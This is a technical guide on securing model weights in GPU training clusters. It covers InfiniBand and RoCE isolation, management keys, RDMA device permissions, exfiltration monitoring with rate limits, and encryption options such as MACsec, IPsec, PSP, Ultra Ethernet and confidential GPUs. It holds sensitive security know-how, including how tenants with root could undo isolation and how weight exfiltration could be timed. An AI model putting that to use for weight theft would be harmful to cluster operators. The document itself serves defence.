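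When a port receives a message with the wrong key, it reports this and waits for the subnet manager to respond. If no response comes within the lease period, the port drops its protection so that a new manager can take over. With a lease of 60 seconds, a subnet manager outage of just over a minute could leave ports open to an attacker. The UFM manual gives a default of 0, which keeps the protection from expiring but makes it harder to recover from a lost key.

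Oracle covers such outages with the adapter setting that stops a host from sending subnet management packets, which NVIDIA calls the SMP firewall or SMP blocker. The operator runs `sudo mlxconfig -d <device> s SM_DISABLE=1` for every card except those of the subnet managers. A tenant with root could reverse this with the same tool, so NVIDIA has a Secure Host feature that locks the setting. Oracle locks it with a private key before handing over a machine.

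The operator should first send a subnet query from a GPU server without the key, for example with `smpquery`, and check that it fails and that the subnet manager logs a bad M_Key. They should then turn on the blocker and repeat the query, because turning it on first would hide a missing M_Key. The query is also better evidence than the value `mlxconfig` prints, since changes made with that tool generally take effect only after a reset.

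The blocker lets other management messages through, including requests to the subnet manager's database. Oracle limits the rate of these requests so that customers can't overload the manager. For a private cluster, a dedicated machine for the subnet manager and a standby is a reasonable minimum. A subnet manager on a GPU server would expose the whole network's configuration to anyone who gained root there.

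UFM now offers profiles for these settings. NVIDIA describes a General profile for single tenants, a Bare Metal Cloud profile with partition isolation, and a Secured Bare Metal Cloud profile that adds full key protection and rate limits. An operator whose cluster includes rented or less trusted machines should consider the secured profile even without outside customers. UFM also computes a Security Health Score from the configuration and logs. The score can detect settings that have changed from their intended values, but it can't replace a connection test.

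### RoCE: let the switch decide who is connected

On RoCE, the Ethernet switches have to enforce isolation. Oracle blocks a host from the RDMA network until the host authenticates with 802.1X, a standard for admitting devices to a switch port. The switch then configures the port for the customer's cluster. The authentication servers are outside the RDMA network.

A private cluster can do something similar with one virtual network (VLAN) per trust group and an access list on each port. The switch should assign the VLAN, because if it accepts whatever tag the host sends, anyone with root on a server can join another group. The access list should allow only the attached card's address as the source, so that a host can't pose as another, and only the group's members as destinations. RoCE version 2 uses UDP port 4791, so the list can allow that port and any other traffic the cluster needs, and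 block the rest.

Operators can easily forget RoCE version 1, which many cards still support. It puts RDMA directly into Ethernet frames without IP addresses, so rules written for IP and UDP don't match it. A rule that drops Ethernet type 0x8915 blocks this traffic.

The test is again `ib_write_bw`, run between groups with both versions of RoCE. Ping results are weak evidence because switches can treat ping and RDMA packets differently. The operator should also configure a false source address on a test machine and check that the switch drops the machine's packets. VLANs and access lists, like partitions, don't encrypt traffic or separate machines in the same group.

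### Decide which processes may use RDMA

On Linux, a program must open a file such as `/dev/infiniband/uverbs0` to create queue pairs or register memory. As of Linux 6.17, the kernel's *uverbs main.c* gives these files mode 0666 by default, which lets every local user open them. According to the kernel documentation, verbs "should be safe for use by non-privileged processes". Taranov and colleagues ran injection attacks from ordinary accounts, so an operator shouldn't rely on this.

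A udev rule, which sets permissions when a device appears, can restrict the files to one group:

`KERNEL=="uverbs*", GROUP="rdma", MODE="0660"`

Only the account that runs the training job should belong to the group. Changing the files' permissions with `chmod` is a common mistake, since the change disappears after a reboot. An administrator can test the rule by rebooting the machine, checking the files with `ls -l /dev/infiniband/uverbs*`, and running `ibv_devinfo` from an ordinary account and from the job's account. The reboot also ends any process that opened a file before the change and would otherwise keep its access.

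Training containers should not include two other kinds of device file. The first kind, the `umad` files, carries management messages. In */dev/.../umad permissions* (Valdes, 2013), a user who wanted a monitoring tool to read port counters pointed out that anyone with write access to these files could change port states. Most monitoring tools don't need `umad`, because Linux also publishes basic port counters under `/sys/class/infiniband`. The second kind, added in newer kernels, allows privileged control of NVIDIA cards, and the Linux kernel's *ucaps.c* restricts these files to root.

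#### Limit pinned memory

Linux limits how much memory an unprivileged process can pin for RDMA. The libibverbs documentation recommends checking the limit with `ulimit -l`, which reports it in kilobytes, and raising it if it is small.

Many clusters raise the locked-memory limit to unlimited for everyone. Raising it only for the job's account is better, because it stops other users from registering large buffers or using up the host's memory, though it doesn't protect weights directly. The job's limit needs some headroom, because the kernel counts a page again each time a program pins it.

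The memory registration limit can differ between an SSH login, a scheduled job and a system service, so the test has to run inside a real job. An ordinary user's attempt to register more memory than the limit allows should fail. The limit doesn't cover GPU memory registered through DMA-BUF.

#### Give each container its own device

Containers normally have private network namespaces, each with its own interfaces and addresses, but RDMA devices aren't automatically separated this way. According to *rdma-system* (Pandit, 2017), Linux has a shared mode, in which every namespace can use every RDMA device, and an exclusive mode, in which each device is visible in only one namespace.

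The operator should run `rdma system set netns exclusive` at boot, before the container software starts, because the command can fail with a "busy" error once a network namespace has been created. The operator can then move a device into a namespace with a command such as `rdma dev set mlx5_3 netns foo` (ManKier, *rdma-dev*).

If several containers on a machine need RDMA, each should get its own virtual function. NeVerMore's local attack assumed the attacker and victim shared a card without virtualisation, so separate virtual functions remove that precondition. On InfiniBand, UFM can also record which virtual GUIDs belong to which physical card, to prevent spoofing between them.

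Host networking undoes this isolation by putting the container back into the host's network namespace, and privileged mode undoes it by giving the container the host's device files. Both are tempting because they make RDMA work immediately. You can test the set-up by running `rdma dev show` and listing `/dev/infiniband` inside a container that shouldn't have RDMA. Neither should show any devices.

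#### Don't share machines between trust levels

Virtual functions do not isolate jobs of different trust levels well enough, as the two network card flaws of July 2026 showed. The scheduler should therefore run jobs of only one trust level on each machine at a time.

Monitoring agents and debugging containers are the usual exceptions to running one job per host, and people rarely think of them as another job. `rdma resource show qp` lists the open queue pairs on a machine, usually with the process that owns them. During training, every entry should belong to the job or the kernel.

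When a machine changes hands, the operator should reinstall the system, check the firmware versions and remove the machine from its old partition. Oracle regularly compares the subnet manager's partition list with its own records, which catches a machine that someone forgot to remove.

### Monitor connections and exits

You can't detect a theft inside the training network from traffic volume. Copying the 140 GB model in the earlier example adds up to only a third of a machine's normal traffic in one training step, and in sharded training a thief may not need to send anything extra. The transfer becomes unusual only when the copy moves to a network that doesn't normally carry weights.

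The machines that join the training network to others therefore need the closest attention:

| Connection | Why it matters | What to allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storage | Checkpoints contain the full model, and other systems may read the same storage | Writes from the job, and reads only by accounts that need them |
| Login machines | People reach them from the office network | Interactive sessions and small files |
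| Management | It can reach the consoles of every server, often below the operating system | Administrators only, with no outbound traffic |
| Logs and metrics | Every server sends data out all day | A fixed destination and a low limit |

An outbound limit makes a theft slower and easier to detect. A 1 Gb/s link can carry 140 GB of weights in 19 minutes, while a link limited to 10 Mb/s takes 31 hours. The thief could shrink the weights to 4 bits each, which reduces the copy to 35 GB and the time to just under 8 hours. The limit has to apply to the cluster's shared exit. If each of eight machines had its own 10 Mb/s limit instead, a thief using all eight could send the 35 GB in about an hour.

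Inside the training network, the most useful records show who connected to whom:

- **Switch flow records.** Ethernet switches can report the source and destination of sampled packets. Even if a switch samples one packet in 10,000, a 140 GB copy in 4 KB packets would still produce about 3,400 samples. InfiniBand tools typically report totals per port instead.
- **Violation alerts.** A healthy cluster should produce very few P_Key mismatches or wrong management keys. Oracle sends both to its security staff.
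- **Connection logs.** The operator can add the eBPF log of new queue pairs described earlier, with its alarm for unlisted addresses.
- **NIC counters.** On Linux, `port_xmit_data` counts units of four bytes, so a reader who forgets this underestimates traffic by a factor of four. NVIDIA cards also count incoming read requests. If a job should use only remote writes, a rise in this number deserves investigation, after allowing for the dummy reads that NCCL may send to its own card.

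Anyone with root on a server can falsify the last two. The switch port at the other end of the cable has its own byte counter, and a lasting difference between its count and the server's suggests a fault or tampering.

NVIDIA's UFM Cyber-AI compares current traffic with past patterns and alerts administrators to deviations. It could reveal a new machine or an unusual transfer at night, but not a thief who records weights as they arrive during training, because that doesn't change the traffic pattern.

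Products that run on a separate network processor can miss traffic that doesn't pass through it. According to the technology reseller WWT, InfiniBand training traffic in NVIDIA's newest systems goes through dedicated cards, not the BlueField-4 processor where NVIDIA's security software runs. The source is a vendor's blog post, so operators should confirm this for their own design.

Operators can test the monitoring by opening a queue pair from a GPU server to an unlisted machine, and by sending a harmless 35 GB file towards the exit. Both actions should raise an alarm.

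### Bedrock: access control inside the switch

None of these records shows which memory a remote machine read. Bedrock, the 2022 research system by Xing and colleagues, would fill this gap for RoCE. It runs on programmable switches, whose operators can write code that processes each packet at full speed. Bedrock has three parts:

1. **Source checks.** The switch stores which port each address belongs to and drops packets that arrive on the wrong one. To separate users on the same machine, small kernel programs record which process owns each queue pair and rewrite its connection details, and the switch translates them back.
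2. **Access control.** The switch checks the memory range and the type of request against a list, so it can refuse a read even if the rkey is valid.
3. **Logging.** The switch records each request's metadata and sends it to a server in batches of eight.

Bedrock's logs would show a thief's remote reads even if the compromised server recorded nothing. In tests, Bedrock blocked the packet-injection attacks and the requests that broke its access rules. The logging server used less than 90% of one processor core.

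The measured overhead was small. Setting up a connection took 7.11 ms instead of 7.04 ms, or 1% longer. On a standard database benchmark, requests took 3.2% longer on average and throughput fell by 1.0%. With request sizes from real systems, requests took 2.94% longer on average and throughput fell by 0.09%.

Switch memory is a bigger constraint. The access-control part used 69% of the switch's range-matching memory with the maximum number of rules. The published figures for all the parts add up to about 90% of that memory and about 96% of the units that keep running counts. The switch also couldn't recompute one of RDMA's checksums after changing a packet, so the researchers turned that checksum off.

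These results come from 25 Gb/s cards and database-style requests, so they don't establish the overhead for a GPU cluster with 400 Gb/s ports. Bedrock's protection also depends on the switches and the cloud provider being trustworthy. Bedrock can't stop a compromised training process from using its permitted connections.

Xing and colleagues released Bedrock's code and cited Alibaba's large-scale use of programmable Tofino switches as a sign that operators could deploy it. Alibaba's use is evidence only that the switches can be deployed, and Intel has since stopped developing new Tofino chips. It is unclear whether anyone runs Bedrock or a close equivalent in production. Oracle's published design relies on partitions, keys and topology checks, and does not inspect individual RDMA requests. An operator should treat Bedrock as a design to ask switch vendors about.

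### Checklist for 64 GPUs in 8 machines

This checklist assumes one training job on InfiniBand, with eight single-port RDMA cards in every machine. Two other machines run the active and standby subnet managers. Storage, login and management use separate Ethernet networks.

| Step | Setting | The test passes if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routes | No default route on the 64 RDMA interfaces, and no forwarding between networks | Office machines can't reach an RDMA address, and GPU servers can't reach the internet through one |
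| Start-up network | A VLAN with the 8 machines, and a firewall on each that admits the other 7 | Scans from the other networks find none of the job's ports open |
| Topology | A file with the GUID and switch port of all 64 cards, both subnet managers and every link between switches | Two swapped cables both go down |
| Default partition | All 64 ports limited, subnet managers full | Every GPU server port shows 0x7fff, and RDMA between servers fails over this partition |
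| Job partition | The 64 cards as full members and nothing else | RDMA works between all 28 pairs of machines and fails from a machine outside |
| Management keys | Random keys per port, replaced daily | A query without the key fails and appears in the log |
| Subnet managers | A random `sm_key` and a list of 2 allowed GUIDs | The active manager ignores a third one |
| SMP blocker | On for all 64 cards, and locked | Subnet queries from all 8 machines fail, and root can't turn the blocker off |
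| Device files | The 8 `uverbs` files on each machine open only to the job's group | An ordinary account can't open them, and the job can |
| Pinned memory | A high limit only for the job's account | A large registration fails from any other account |
| Containers | Exclusive mode, with all 8 devices in the job's container | Other containers see no RDMA device |
| Scheduling | Whole machines, one trust level at a time | Every queue pair belongs to the job or the kernel |
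| Connection log | Alerts for any RDMA partner other than the 64 cards | A test connection to another machine raises an alarm |
| Exit | 10 Mb/s in total for everything except storage | A 35 GB test file raises an alarm before it finishes |

Each machine runs only one container, which can use the physical cards directly, so this cluster needs no virtual functions. If the cluster had a separate storage partition on the same InfiniBand network, the GPU servers could join it as limited members and the storage servers as full members.

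On a RoCE cluster, other steps replace the topology file, partitions, keys and subnet managers. The operator would authenticate all 64 ports with 802.1X, have the switches assign them to one VLAN, and give each port an access list that allows only its own source address and the other 63 addresses as destinations. To test the isolation, the operator would send packets with a false source address, packets with a false VLAN tag, and RDMA writes from outside the 64 ports in both versions of RoCE.

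The operator should repeat the relevant tests after each hardware repair and each firmware, kernel or container-software update, because any of these can reset a setting without an error message.

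## Encrypt the traffic between machines

Isolation limits who can join the training network, but the switches and cables still carry weights in plaintext. Encryption can fix this, and the methods differ mainly in where they encrypt and decrypt the data.

Most of them use AES-GCM, a cipher that also computes an authentication tag for each packet, so the receiver can reject forged or altered packets.

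| Method | Plaintext ends in | Plaintext begins again in | Who holds the keys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MACsec | The sending port | The next switch, and every switch after it | The devices at both ends of each cable |
| IPsec in the NIC | The sending NIC | The receiving NIC | Both NICs, and the operating systems that configure them |
| PSP | The sending NIC | The receiving NIC | Both NICs, and the software that passes keys between them |
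| Ultra Ethernet security | The sending NIC | The receiving NIC | Every member of a group, and a key server |
| AWS's built-in encryption | AWS's card in the sending machine | AWS's card in the receiving machine | Probably AWS's cards |
| TLS in Gloo | The sending process | The receiving process | Both processes |

### MACsec protects cables

MACsec (IEEE 802.1AE) encrypts Ethernet frames between two directly connected devices. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* describes it as mainly port-to-port, hop-to-hop protection. Each switch decrypts the frame and encrypts it again for the next cable, so weights that cross three switches are in plaintext inside each one.

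The authentication also covers only one cable at a time, so if another tenant's server sends a forged RDMA packet over its own valid link, the switch accepts it and forwards it with a new, valid tag.

MACsec works underneath RoCE, so the application doesn't need to change. Inavolu and Hasan (2026) built such a system with OCTEON cards, which have their own processors, and describe it in the slides *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs*. The card copies data from host memory over PCIe into its own buffer, software on the card builds the RoCE packets, and a hardware block encrypts them on the way to the port. The data is therefore unencrypted in host memory, on the PCIe bus and in the card's memory. Inavolu and Hasan claim full line rate but give no measurements in the slides.

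NVIDIA lists MACsec among the features of its ConnectX-8 network card. MACsec is most useful for cables that leave a locked room, such as those between two buildings.

### IPsec protects the path between two NICs

RoCEv2 packets are IP packets, so IPsec can encrypt and authenticate the RDMA headers and data between machines, and the switches need only the outer IP addresses to forward the packets. The NIC has to run IPsec because RDMA packets bypass the kernel's IPsec code.

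According to NVIDIA's *IPsec Full Offload*, ConnectX-6 Dx, ConnectX-6 Lx, ConnectX-7 and BlueField-2 support full offload on hardware models with encryption enabled, but the plain ConnectX-6 doesn't. An inventory that lists only "ConnectX-6" therefore doesn't show whether a card supports it. ConnectX-8 also supports IPsec.

*Securing InfiniBand Networks with End-Point Encryption*, Diamond's 2022 US Air Force thesis, reports nearly 86 Gb/s for RoCEv2 traffic with IPsec on a BlueField-2. Packet headers account for part of the gap between this and the card's nominal 100 Gb/s. NVIDIA warns that bandwidth may be limited on BlueField-2 and ConnectX-6 Dx when a large share of traffic at 100 Gb/s or more uses IPsec. At the 2025 Hot Chips processor conference, NVIDIA claimed "line rate network encryption" for ConnectX-8. Operators can check this claim by running `ib_write_bw` with encryption on and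 off.

IPsec has two weaknesses on GPU clusters. Taranov (2021) points out that the operating system sets IPsec policies per remote address, and that IPsec does not distinguish between queue pairs. This is why the NeVerMore injection from a local account still worked with IPsec on. Anyone with root can also change the policies.

The other weakness is the number of keys. IPsec uses a separate key for each direction, so a card that talks to all 63 others in the 64-GPU example needs 126 keys. In a cluster of 100,000 cards, a card that talked to all the others would need almost 200,000.

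### PSP stores fewer keys

Google designed PSP to avoid storing so many keys. The receiving card has a master key that stays in its hardware. For each connection, the card derives a new key from the master key and a number, and software sends the new key and the number to the sender. The sender includes the number in every packet, so the receiving card can recompute the key instead of storing it.

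IETF's *EESP Stateless Encryption* (2026), a draft for an internet standard, proposes a similar approach and lists clusters for high-performance computing as one use.

PSP authenticates its own header and the encrypted packet that follows. Two programs on the same machine can have different keys, which could stop the local injection attack if the NIC ties each key to a single queue pair. A buyer should ask the vendor whether it does. The software also has to send the derived keys over a protected channel, because anyone eavesdropping on an unencrypted start-up socket could decrypt the weights later.

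ConnectX-8 supports PSP, and Broadcom (2026) lists it as a security option for AI networks, but neither vendor's material gives a measured overhead for RDMA over PSP. The closest evidence from production is for a different Google design. *1RMA* (Singhvi, Akella and colleagues, 2020) describes a NIC with its own remote-memory protocol that encrypted traffic at its full rate of 100 Gb/s in Google's data centres. Ports running at 400 and 800 Gb/s need much faster encryption circuits.

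### sRDMA: encryption inside the RDMA transport

IPsec and PSP wrap RDMA packets in another protocol. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2020), in *sRDMA*, proposed adding encryption to the InfiniBand transport itself, so that it would work on both InfiniBand and RoCE:

1. The program creates a secure queue pair and gives the NIC a key. It chooses whether the NIC should authenticate the header, authenticate the whole packet, or also encrypt the data.
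2. The sending NIC adds a small header with an authentication code. Three bits that the RDMA header doesn't otherwise use give the size of the code, and a value of zero marks an ordinary packet, which keeps the design compatible with existing traffic.
3. Both NICs count packets with 64-bit numbers but send only the lowest 24 bits. RDMA's normal 24-bit counter repeats after about 80 milliseconds at 200 million packets per second, which would let an attacker replay old packets.
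4. The receiving NIC checks the packet before it writes anything to memory.

With one 16-byte key per connection, 10,000 connections would need 160 KB of keys. sRDMA can instead store a single 16-byte key for a whole protection domain and derive each connection's key from it, the ports' addresses and the queue pair numbers. The NIC still needs a 10-byte counter for each connection.

The design also includes cryptographic tokens that give access to part of a memory region. In a system like TensorHub, these tokens could let each receiver read only its own shard.

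Taranov and colleagues built a prototype on Broadcom Stingray cards, which have eight Arm processor cores, and report that it reached line rate and added less than 9% to latency. Extra latency matters little for weights, because a transfer of many gigabytes depends mainly on throughput. But the cards were much slower than today's 400 Gb/s ports, so the result doesn't establish the overhead on a current cluster.

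NVIDIA doesn't list sRDMA among the features of ConnectX-8, but sRDMA did influence Ultra Ethernet. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm et al., 2025) lists sRDMA and ReDMArk among the inspirations for Ultra Ethernet's security layer, along with PSP, IPsec and MACsec. Hoefler also co-authored the sRDMA paper.

### Ultra Ethernet's security layer

Ultra Ethernet is an open standard for AI and supercomputer networks, developed by a consortium whose founders include AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Meta and Microsoft. Its transport replaces the InfiniBand transport that RoCE uses. The security layer, TSS, is optional.

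TSS authenticates the IP addresses, the transport headers and the data with a 256-bit key and a 16-byte tag. The operator can leave some headers unencrypted to make troubleshooting easier. Switches may still mark packets to signal congestion, or cut off a packet's data when a queue is full. TSS doesn't authenticate these changes, so a malicious switch could slow a transfer but couldn't read the weights or replace them without being detected.

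A management server gives every member of a group, called a secure domain, the same key. Members can encrypt with this key directly, or derive a separate key for each sender from it and the sender's address. Either way, a compromised member could work out the other members' keys, read their traffic and pose as them. An operator who rents inference machines should therefore keep them out of the trainers' domain.

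AES-GCM also limits how many packets one key may encrypt. Hoefler and colleagues put the limit between 2^27 and 2^34.5 packets, depending on the security assumptions. If 64 ports each sent 50 GB/s in 4 KB packets and all used the domain key directly, they would reach the lower limit in 0.17 seconds and the higher one in 31 seconds. If each sender used its own derived key, reaching those limits would take 11 seconds and 33 minutes. TSS can change the derived keys automatically as the packet count rises.

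TSS also has to stop attackers from resending valid packets they have recorded, for example to put old weights back into a buffer. When two machines start communicating, either they agree on a random starting number, which takes one round trip, or the receiver rejects any number below the last one it stored.

Hardware support is at an early stage:

- Rambus sells circuit designs for TSS that chip makers can build into their products, with speeds of up to 1.6 Tb/s.
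- Broadcom lists TSS group keys as an option for AI networks.
- Lockwood, in *Ultra Ethernet*, notes that AMD's Pollara 400 card is "Ultra Ethernet ready". Because TSS is optional, this label doesn't show that the card can encrypt.

The standard is also still changing in small ways. Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (July 2026) clarify how devices create a mask the cipher uses in one key mode. Cards that created the mask differently couldn't decrypt each other's packets, so a buyer who mixes vendors should test their cards together.

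Adopting Ultra Ethernet also changes the software. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification v1.0.2* (2026) describes how a collective library could use the transport through a plugin and libfabric, both of which would run in the process that holds the weights.

### Native InfiniBand has no advertised payload encryption

NVIDIA's documents don't indicate that native InfiniBand encrypts data as of 2026. The ConnectX-8 manual covers both InfiniBand and Ethernet and lists IPsec, MACsec and PSP. But MACsec encrypts Ethernet frames, and IPsec and PSP need IP packets, which native InfiniBand doesn't use for RDMA. NVIDIA lists in-network reduction, adaptive routing and congestion control as features of its newest InfiniBand platform, but not encryption.

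NVIDIA's claim at Hot Chips leaves it unclear whether the encryption covers InfiniBand, because ConnectX-8 works with both Ethernet and InfiniBand and the slide doesn't limit the encryption to Ethernet. An operator should ask NVIDIA to state in writing whether their specific card and firmware version encrypt native InfiniBand RDMA. Until then, it is safest to assume that anyone who can read a packet can read the weights.

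An InfiniBand operator who needs encryption can switch suitable cards to Ethernet and use RoCE with IPsec, but this change also requires Ethernet switches. Ordinary IP traffic can run over InfiniBand with the kernel's IPsec, but it loses the speed of RDMA. The remaining option is to encrypt the weights before they reach the NIC, for example on the GPU.

### AWS encrypts traffic in its own cards

Some AWS machines automatically encrypt traffic to each other using Nitro hardware. AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* lists among them GPU machines from the P4d to the P6e-GB200 and machines with AWS's Trainium chips. The encryption uses 256-bit keys and authenticates the data. Both machines must be in the same region and in the same or directly linked private networks, and the traffic can't pass through a load balancer or similar device.

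According to AWS's *Data protection*, part of its guidance for high-performance computing, this encryption covers traffic through the Elastic Fabric Adapter, its RDMA-like network. AWS claims "no impact on network performance", but customers can't turn the encryption off on the same machine to compare.

In its documentation, AWS says that the keys for local solid-state drives stay inside a hardware module that its staff can't access, but it gives no such assurance for the network keys. In any case, AWS makes the cards that encrypt the traffic, so a customer who wants protection from AWS needs another method.

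Customers can check some of this in AWS's network logs. In November 2025, AWS added a field that shows whether Nitro hardware, TLS or both encrypted a connection. Customers should first confirm that the logs include the training traffic.

### TLS in Gloo covers only TCP

TLS, the protocol that secures websites, encrypts data inside the sending process. Gloo has a TLS version of its TCP transport, which PyTorch uses when `GLOO_DEVICE_TRANSPORT` is set to `TCP_TLS`. Each process loads a certificate and a private key, and the two ends check each other's certificates. Not every PyTorch build includes this option, so it needs a test run before anyone relies on it.

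Gloo's TLS keeps plaintext out of the kernel's network buffers, the NIC and the switches, which none of the NIC-based methods can do. It needs no special network hardware, but the CPU does the encryption, and the weights are already in host memory by then. Nobody has published measurements of the overhead for large weight transfers that would help an operator plan, so the best way to estimate it is to time a checkpoint gather with and without TLS.

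The protection doesn't extend to NCCL or to Gloo's InfiniBand transport. Hasan and Inavolu warn that TLS and the kernel's IPsec can leave RDMA traffic unprotected, and list model weights among the data at risk. The kernel's IPsec can still protect NCCL's start-up sockets and any weights that NCCL sends over TCP. Gloo's TLS doesn't encrypt the shared store where processes publish their addresses, but an impostor who reads an address there still needs a valid certificate.

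### In-network reduction needs plaintext

AES-GCM encrypts a number by flipping some of its bits, according to a secret stream that the sender and the receiver can both compute. A switch that adds two encrypted numbers gets a useless result. Suppose one GPU encrypts 1 with the secret value 6, and another encrypts 10 with the secret value 3. Flipping the matching bits turns 1 into 7 and 10 into 9. The switch adds these to get 16, and undoing both flips gives 21 instead of 11. The authentication tags wouldn't match the sum either.

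In *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024) raise the related problem that encrypted headers don't suit networks that compute in the switch.

An operator could give the switch the keys, but the switch would then hold the plaintext, as it does with MACsec. A cipher that allows addition would let the switch sum encrypted values without the keys, but none of the methods above uses one, so an operator using them must choose between end-to-end encryption and in-network reduction.

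Encryption conflicts with in-network reduction only for gradients, since all-gathers and broadcasts involve no addition. Turning off in-network reduction nearly doubles what each GPU sends in a large all-reduce. Leaving the gradients in plaintext avoids this extra traffic, but it is safe only if no attacker could have the starting weights.

### The NIC still handles plaintext

When the NIC encrypts traffic, it first reads the weights from GPU or host memory. The weights cross the PCIe bus in plaintext unless something else encrypts them, and the NIC holds both the weights and the keys. Encryption by the NIC therefore doesn't limit what malicious NIC firmware can copy.

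ConnectX-8 also contains a PCIe switch, so the same chip can sit on the path between a GPU and other devices. NVIDIA reduces the risk with secure boot and signed firmware updates, which make it hard to install rewritten firmware but don't help if the signed firmware has a flaw.

Hoefler and colleagues acknowledge that Ultra Ethernet's security layer doesn't cover host memory. They recommend combining it with TDISP, a standard for protecting the link between a device and a confidential virtual machine.

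### Test the encryption from outside the host

A capture on the sending machine can show plaintext even when encryption works, because the NIC encrypts later. The test has to take place on the network:

1. Send a buffer filled with a repeated, recognisable pattern from one GPU server to another with encryption off.
2. Copy the traffic from a switch port to a capture machine and confirm that the pattern is visible.
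3. Turn encryption on, repeat the transfer and confirm that the pattern is gone.

For MACsec, the capture has to come from a tap on the cable, since the switch decrypts the frames before copying them.

Once IPsec or PSP is in use, the switches should also block UDP port 4791. Encryption hides this port number, so the rule drops only RoCEv2 packets that a misconfigured card sends in plaintext. The access lists that previously allowed port 4791 need to change at the same time to admit the encrypted packets.

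### Match each method to the attackers

Encrypting network traffic mostly helps against attackers in the network. The table splits two of the five attackers from the first section because encryption's effect differs between a switch and a NIC, and between a cable and the inside of a server.

| Method | Compromised process in the job | Another tenant | Malicious switch | Malicious NIC | Machine's operator | Cable tap | Probe inside the server |
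| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Native InfiniBand, no encryption | No | Partly, through partitions and keys | No | No | No | No | No |
| MACsec | No | No, beyond keeping unknown devices off a link | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| IPsec in the NIC | No | Yes from another machine, no from the same one | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| PSP | No | Yes from another machine, and from the same one if the NIC ties keys to queue pairs | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
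| Ultra Ethernet security | No | Yes, if the tenant is outside the secure domain | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| AWS's built-in encryption | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| TLS in Gloo | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the IOMMU keeps the NIC out of the job's memory | No | Yes | Only on the way to the NIC |

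## Use confidential computing across GPUs and machines

Confidential computing is designed to protect model weights from the operator of the machine, which none of the network encryption methods do. The hardware prevents the rest of the machine from accessing a workload's memory and signs a report on the software it started. The owner of the weights can check that report before sending them.

Confidential computing on NVIDIA's GPUs also requires a CPU that supports Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The CPU uses these features to run a confidential virtual machine (VM), whose memory the host's operating system can't read. The training process, NCCL and the GPU driver all run inside this VM.

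The Hopper GPU generation includes the H100 and H200, and the Blackwell generation includes the B200 and B300. None of the studies below tested an AMD GPU, so an operator who uses RCCL needs AMD's documentation to learn what its GPUs protect.

### What the GPU locks

In confidential mode, most of the GPU's memory becomes a protected region. An article in ACM Queue describes two firewalls around it. One blocks the CPU from the whole region and from most of the GPU's control registers, and the other blocks GPUs connected over NVLink. Other devices can still access the small remainder of the memory.

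*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes how software in the VM checks the GPU before using it, a process called attestation. The GPU signs a report with a key derived from a secret fused into the chip. The software follows the certificates back to NVIDIA, checks whether NVIDIA has revoked any, and compares the report's measurements of firmware and settings with NVIDIA's reference values.

NVIDIA (2025) warns in its release notes for driver branch 580 that a GPU started in developer-tools mode is immediately marked as ready for work, although it fails attestation. Operators should therefore check the attestation result, not the ready flag.

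### CPU to GPU: bounce buffers

The GPU can't read the VM's private memory, and the VM can't read the GPU's protected memory. They exchange data through a bounce buffer, an area of host memory that both can reach. The operator can reach it too, so it must hold only ciphertext. Loading weights should work like this:

1. NVIDIA's CUDA driver, running in the VM, encrypts a block of weights with AES-GCM and writes the result to the bounce buffer.
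2. A copy engine, the GPU's unit for moving data, fetches the ciphertext over PCIe.
3. The copy engine checks the authentication tag and decrypts the block into protected memory.

Each direction has its own key, and counters stop an attacker from replaying old ciphertext.

The CPU's share of this work is slow. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured about 10 GB/s for large transfers to a B200. Only about one CPU core at a time did the encryption for each GPU, and using 16 threads instead of one cut the speed from 10.2 to 5.4 GB/s. The study also reports 3.5 GB/s, compared with 51.6 GB/s without confidential computing. It doesn't explain why its 10 and 3.5 GB/s figures differ, so operators should measure their own machines.

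This slowdown affects an inference server only when it loads weights. The 140 GB model from the earlier example would take 1.75 seconds to load into eight GPUs at 10 GB/s each, or 5 seconds at 3.5 GB/s. Even if a reinforcement-learning system replaced the weights every five minutes, loading them would take less than 2% of the time.

### GPU to GPU: plaintext on Hopper, encrypted on Blackwell

| Path | Hopper, one GPU per VM | Hopper, Protected PCIe mode | Blackwell, up to eight GPUs per VM |
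| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPU to GPU | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted, through bounce buffers |
| GPU to GPU over NVLink | Not available | Plaintext | Encrypted |
| GPU directly to NIC | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Weights in GPU memory | Plaintext behind access controls | Plaintext behind access controls | Plaintext behind access controls |

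The first confidential mode for the H100 allowed only one GPU per VM, which ruled out models split across GPUs. Protected PCIe mode lifted that limit by giving one VM all eight GPUs in a server and the four switch chips that connect them. NVIDIA removed NVLink encryption from this mode to improve performance. Attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs.

Since one VM has the whole NVLink network, no other customer can listen on it, but someone with physical access to the links still could. In sharded training, every layer of the model crosses these links in plaintext on every pass.

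NVIDIA also supports only NCCL for communication between GPUs in Protected PCIe mode, so a weight-transfer system built on Mooncake or NIXL would be unsupported. The mode can't replace its encryption keys while the VM runs. NVIDIA notes that an attacker with superuser access could collect ciphertext and try to break it, and recommends restarting the VM to get new keys.

Blackwell GPUs have encryption hardware built into NVLink that runs at close to full link speed, according to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. NVIDIA says its B200 and B300 servers support encrypted NVLink across as many as eight GPUs. Support depends on the software version. The August 2025 release notes still limited Blackwell to one GPU per VM, but Asad and Grunseid ran eight B200s together in 2026 with driver 595. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*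 lists the supported combinations of GPU, firmware and driver.

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a single protected domain of 72 next-generation Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs. The 64-GPU sharding group from the earlier example would fit inside it, so the group's all-gathers could run entirely over NVLink. I found no independent test of this.

### What NVLink encryption costs

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company. They measured speed and assumed the protections work, so their study is not evidence that the weights are safe.

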